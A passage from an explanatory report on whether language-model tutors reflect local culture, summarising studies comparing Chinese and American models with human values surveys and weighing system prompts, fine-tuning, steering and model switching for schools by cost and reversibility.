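Larger comparisons with real people's answers suggest the opposite. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire about morality and 19 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether divorce is justifiable. On both, all the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the values questions, the models' similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This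 gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese helped only slightly.

The morality questionnaire is weaker evidence because it separates the two populations poorly. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. The values survey doesn't have this problem, and its result fits the map of countries, where Nguyen and Ahmad found several Chinese models on the Western side.

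*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared American and Chinese models on eight tasks that reveal cultural differences in people. In one, the model chooses which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans more often pair it with the dog. The difference between the American and Chinese models matched the human pattern on 7 of the 18 measures, contradicted it on 9 and was absent on 2. The study used only one text model and one image generator from each country, but it gives little support to choosing a model by its origin.

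Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers compared. Suppose Chinese people average 2 and Americans 4 on a scale from harmony to autonomy, while Chinese models average 3.5 and American models 4.2. Researchers who compare the models with each other will find that the Chinese ones favour harmony more, but those who compare them with people will find that both are closer to Americans. The age of the models may matter too, since Tan, Han and colleagues tested versions of ErnieBot older than the Baidu model in the other two studies.

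A model's origin may still affect how well people work with it. In an experiment, Tan, Han and colleagues found that users whose culture matched the model's produced more useful solutions to creative tasks about local matters. The solutions were no more original, and the match didn't help with global tasks. They attribute the benefit to flow, a state of absorption in the work, and found the same pattern among employees and their supervisors. A student planning a campaign to clean up a local river might benefit in the same way, but the study measured creative work, not learning.

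A local model can also bring new biases. Haslett and colleagues point out that the Chinese government requires models built there to embed socialist values. This could influence a politics lesson even if the model's views on family life remain close to those of Americans. A model's origin is therefore a reason to test it on particular subjects rather than assume that it suits local students.

### What a school system can use

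A school system that rents a commercial model can still ask a company to adapt a model for it, or it can run a smaller open model itself, so training and model choice are worth comparing with a change to the system prompt.

| Method | What it costs | How to undo it | What teachers can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the system prompt | Staff time for writing and testing | Restore the old wording | The full instructions |
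| Training on local texts | Computing, local material and specialists | Return to a saved copy of the model | The training texts, if the developer publishes them |
| Training on preferences | The same, plus paid raters | Return to a saved copy | The comparisons, if the developer publishes them |
| Activation steering | Specialists and an open model, but little computing | Set α to 0 | The dilemmas, but not what each number does |
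| Switching models | A new licence and a new audit | Switch back, if the old model is still available | Whatever the company publishes |

Computing may be the smallest part of the cost. Continued pretraining of *NileChat* took 750 hours on four A100 processors, or 3,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, that would cost $6,000. But the model is far smaller than those behind most commercial tutors, and the estimate excludes the cost of training texts, staff and repeating the work when a better base model appears.

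It is also hard to undo only part of a model's training. A developer can go back to the earlier version, but can't remove one unwanted change from the new version the way a teacher can delete a line from a prompt. Some methods train a small add-on and leave the model's original weights unchanged, which makes it easier to remove the whole change. But a teacher still can't read the add-on to find out why the tutor now describes an event differently.

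A ministry with a good curriculum can give it to the tutor as course material before paying anyone to train a model on it. Teachers can read and correct that material, and a new edition takes effect as soon as the school uploads it. Yoo and colleagues didn't compare this approach with fine-tuning, so the ministry would have to test whether it works as well.

The same test can show whether a school needs training. If a tutor uses *ropani* and *aana* correctly when told to, it already knows Nepal's units of land, and a line in the system prompt will probably be enough. If it wrongly converts one ropani to 10 aana, the school should add the right figure to the course material. Training becomes worth its cost when there are too many such gaps to list.
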